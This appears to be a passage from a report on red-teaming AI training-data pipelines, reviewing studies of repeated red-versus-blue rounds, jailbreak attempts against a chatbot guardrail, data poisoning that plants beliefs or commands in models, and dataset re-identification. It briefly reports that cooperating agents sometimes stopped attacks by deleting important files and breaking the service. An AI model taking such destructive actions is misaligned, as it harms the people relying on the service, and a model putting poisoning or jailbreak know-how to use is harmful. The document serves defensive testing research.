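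### Evidence that rounds help

Nobody has yet published a full exercise of this kind on the data pipeline of a large language model. The closest evidence on repeated rounds comes from software repair and chatbot guardrails. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play both teams. In the first experiment, the red agent attacked a pharmacy management program that had ten known flaws and reported what it found. The blue agent then changed the code, and the red agent attacked the new version. The agents repeated this for up to five rounds.

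The blue agent's success rate passed that of a group of cooperating agents in round three, at 80%, and reached 90% in round five. In up to 60% of cases, the cooperating agents stopped an attack by breaking the service, for example by deleting important files. This never happened in the red-blue version. Huang and colleagues credit the red agent's precise reports, which told the blue agent what to fix. Similar reports might let a blue team working on data remove one bad source instead of a whole category of text.

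In the second experiment, the red agent tried to get harmful answers past a chatbot's guardrail, and the blue agent added rules after each round. Over four rounds, the share of attacks the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, so more than half still worked in the final round. The average number of turns a successful attack needed rose from 1.5 to 11. The later guardrails also did better against the earlier attacks and slightly better against unseen ones. On one outside benchmark, the guardrail's success rate rose from 96% to 99%, though 96% left little room for improvement.

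These results are encouraging, but they come from only ten flaws in one program. Even a perfect score would have been compatible with a failure rate of 26%. Both agents in the software experiment also used the same model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, so a flaw that the model tended to overlook could have escaped both teams. A data exercise has the same weakness if one model writes the poison and reviews the dataset. Using different models, or people with different backgrounds, reduces the risk that both teams will miss the same flaw.

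The biggest difference from a data pipeline is that the red agent could see at once whether a patch had stopped its attack, whereas a data red team may have to train a model first. Feedback comes sooner in systems that retrain continuously. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) simulates an attacker who slips altered files into the training data of a malware detector. Security companies automate such pipelines because, by one estimate, about 560,000 new malware samples appear every day. A red team testing one of these pipelines could measure the effect of its poison at the next scheduled update.

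In *Putting Privacy to the Test*, Jansen, Ulmann and colleagues (2026) used human teams to check whether a real dataset about 12 privacy experts was anonymous enough to publish. In the first round, the attacker worked out how the study had recruited people on a freelancing website, then identified by name four participants whose public profiles mentioned the study. The attacker could also link all four to private details, such as their age, and to their scores on the study's tasks.

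The blue team replaced most countries with broader regions, separated personal details from the scores, and published those details only as group summaries. This did little harm to the study, which did not need to link personal details to scores. The blue team kept the name of the freelancing website because readers need it to judge the study.

A new attacker then spent about eight hours on the revised data and identified two people, using countries that the blue team had forgotten to remove from an accompanying document. The attacker could not link either person to their scores with any certainty. The blue team removed the countries and the times when people took part, but did not test the data a third time.

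Jansen and colleagues changed attackers partly because of staff changes and partly to get a fresh view. The new attacker found a mistake that the first round had missed, but the change also makes the rounds harder to compare, because the second attacker may have been less skilled. It would be fairest to have the old attacker repeat the first attack and a new one look for other attacks. Consent is also an issue for any pipeline with personal data. The participants had agreed to let the research group use their personal data, and Jansen and colleagues recommend that consent forms mention red teaming explicitly.

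### Who runs the teams

*Organization Matters* found that companies often combine the two roles. It drew on interviews with 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming. One described a working day in which he looked up new threats, designed and ran attacks, wrote the report and suggested fixes. Another said her team divided an app into areas, attacked them and worked out how to repair them.

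Combining the red and blue teams takes fewer people and gets problems fixed sooner. But people who design a repair have a reason not to look too hard for its flaws, and they tend to test only what they thought of while building it. A company that can't afford two full teams can still have someone who didn't design the repair retest it. Jansen and colleagues found that one person per team is enough, provided both are willing to admit weaknesses.

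Management can also spoil a test. A contractor told the interviewers that executives, furious about a simulated attack, had ordered his team to stop. "They want the blue team to win", he said. This is a good reason to agree in advance who may stop an exercise and on what grounds, and to have the red team report to someone not responsible for the pipeline.

The interviews also suggest that testing often happens just before release, which is too late for training data. Most interviewees tested the output of finished models, and more than half had less than a year's experience, so the study is better evidence about pressures inside companies than about data pipelines.

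### Cost and timing

In 2017, Microsoft typically ran red-team exercises once every four months, while its blue team was constantly building new detectors. Siva Kumar and colleagues add that most companies could not afford their own red team. Automation may lower the cost, but 11 of the red teamers in *Organization Matters* avoided the available automated tools despite having high hopes for such tools.

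For data pipelines, the time and compute a round takes depend mostly on whether it requires training. Measuring inclusion and detection requires only a copy of the filters, so a team could do it every time a filter changes. Measuring attack success requires at least two training runs, which small models keep manageable. The largest model in Graf and colleagues' experiments, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours to train on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips.

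Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Planted beliefs faded more in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested, while the planted command in the agent experiments worked better in larger models. A developer could run most rounds on small models and repeat only the most worrying attacks on a larger one.

Pretraining attacks are the hardest to rehearse, because the planted behaviour has to survive every later stage of training. *AI Integrity* recommends government-led exercises at the leading AI companies but says it is "uncertain how to red team such attacks". A developer can at least test the filters at full scale and the later training stages on a smaller model, as long as it reports the two results separately.
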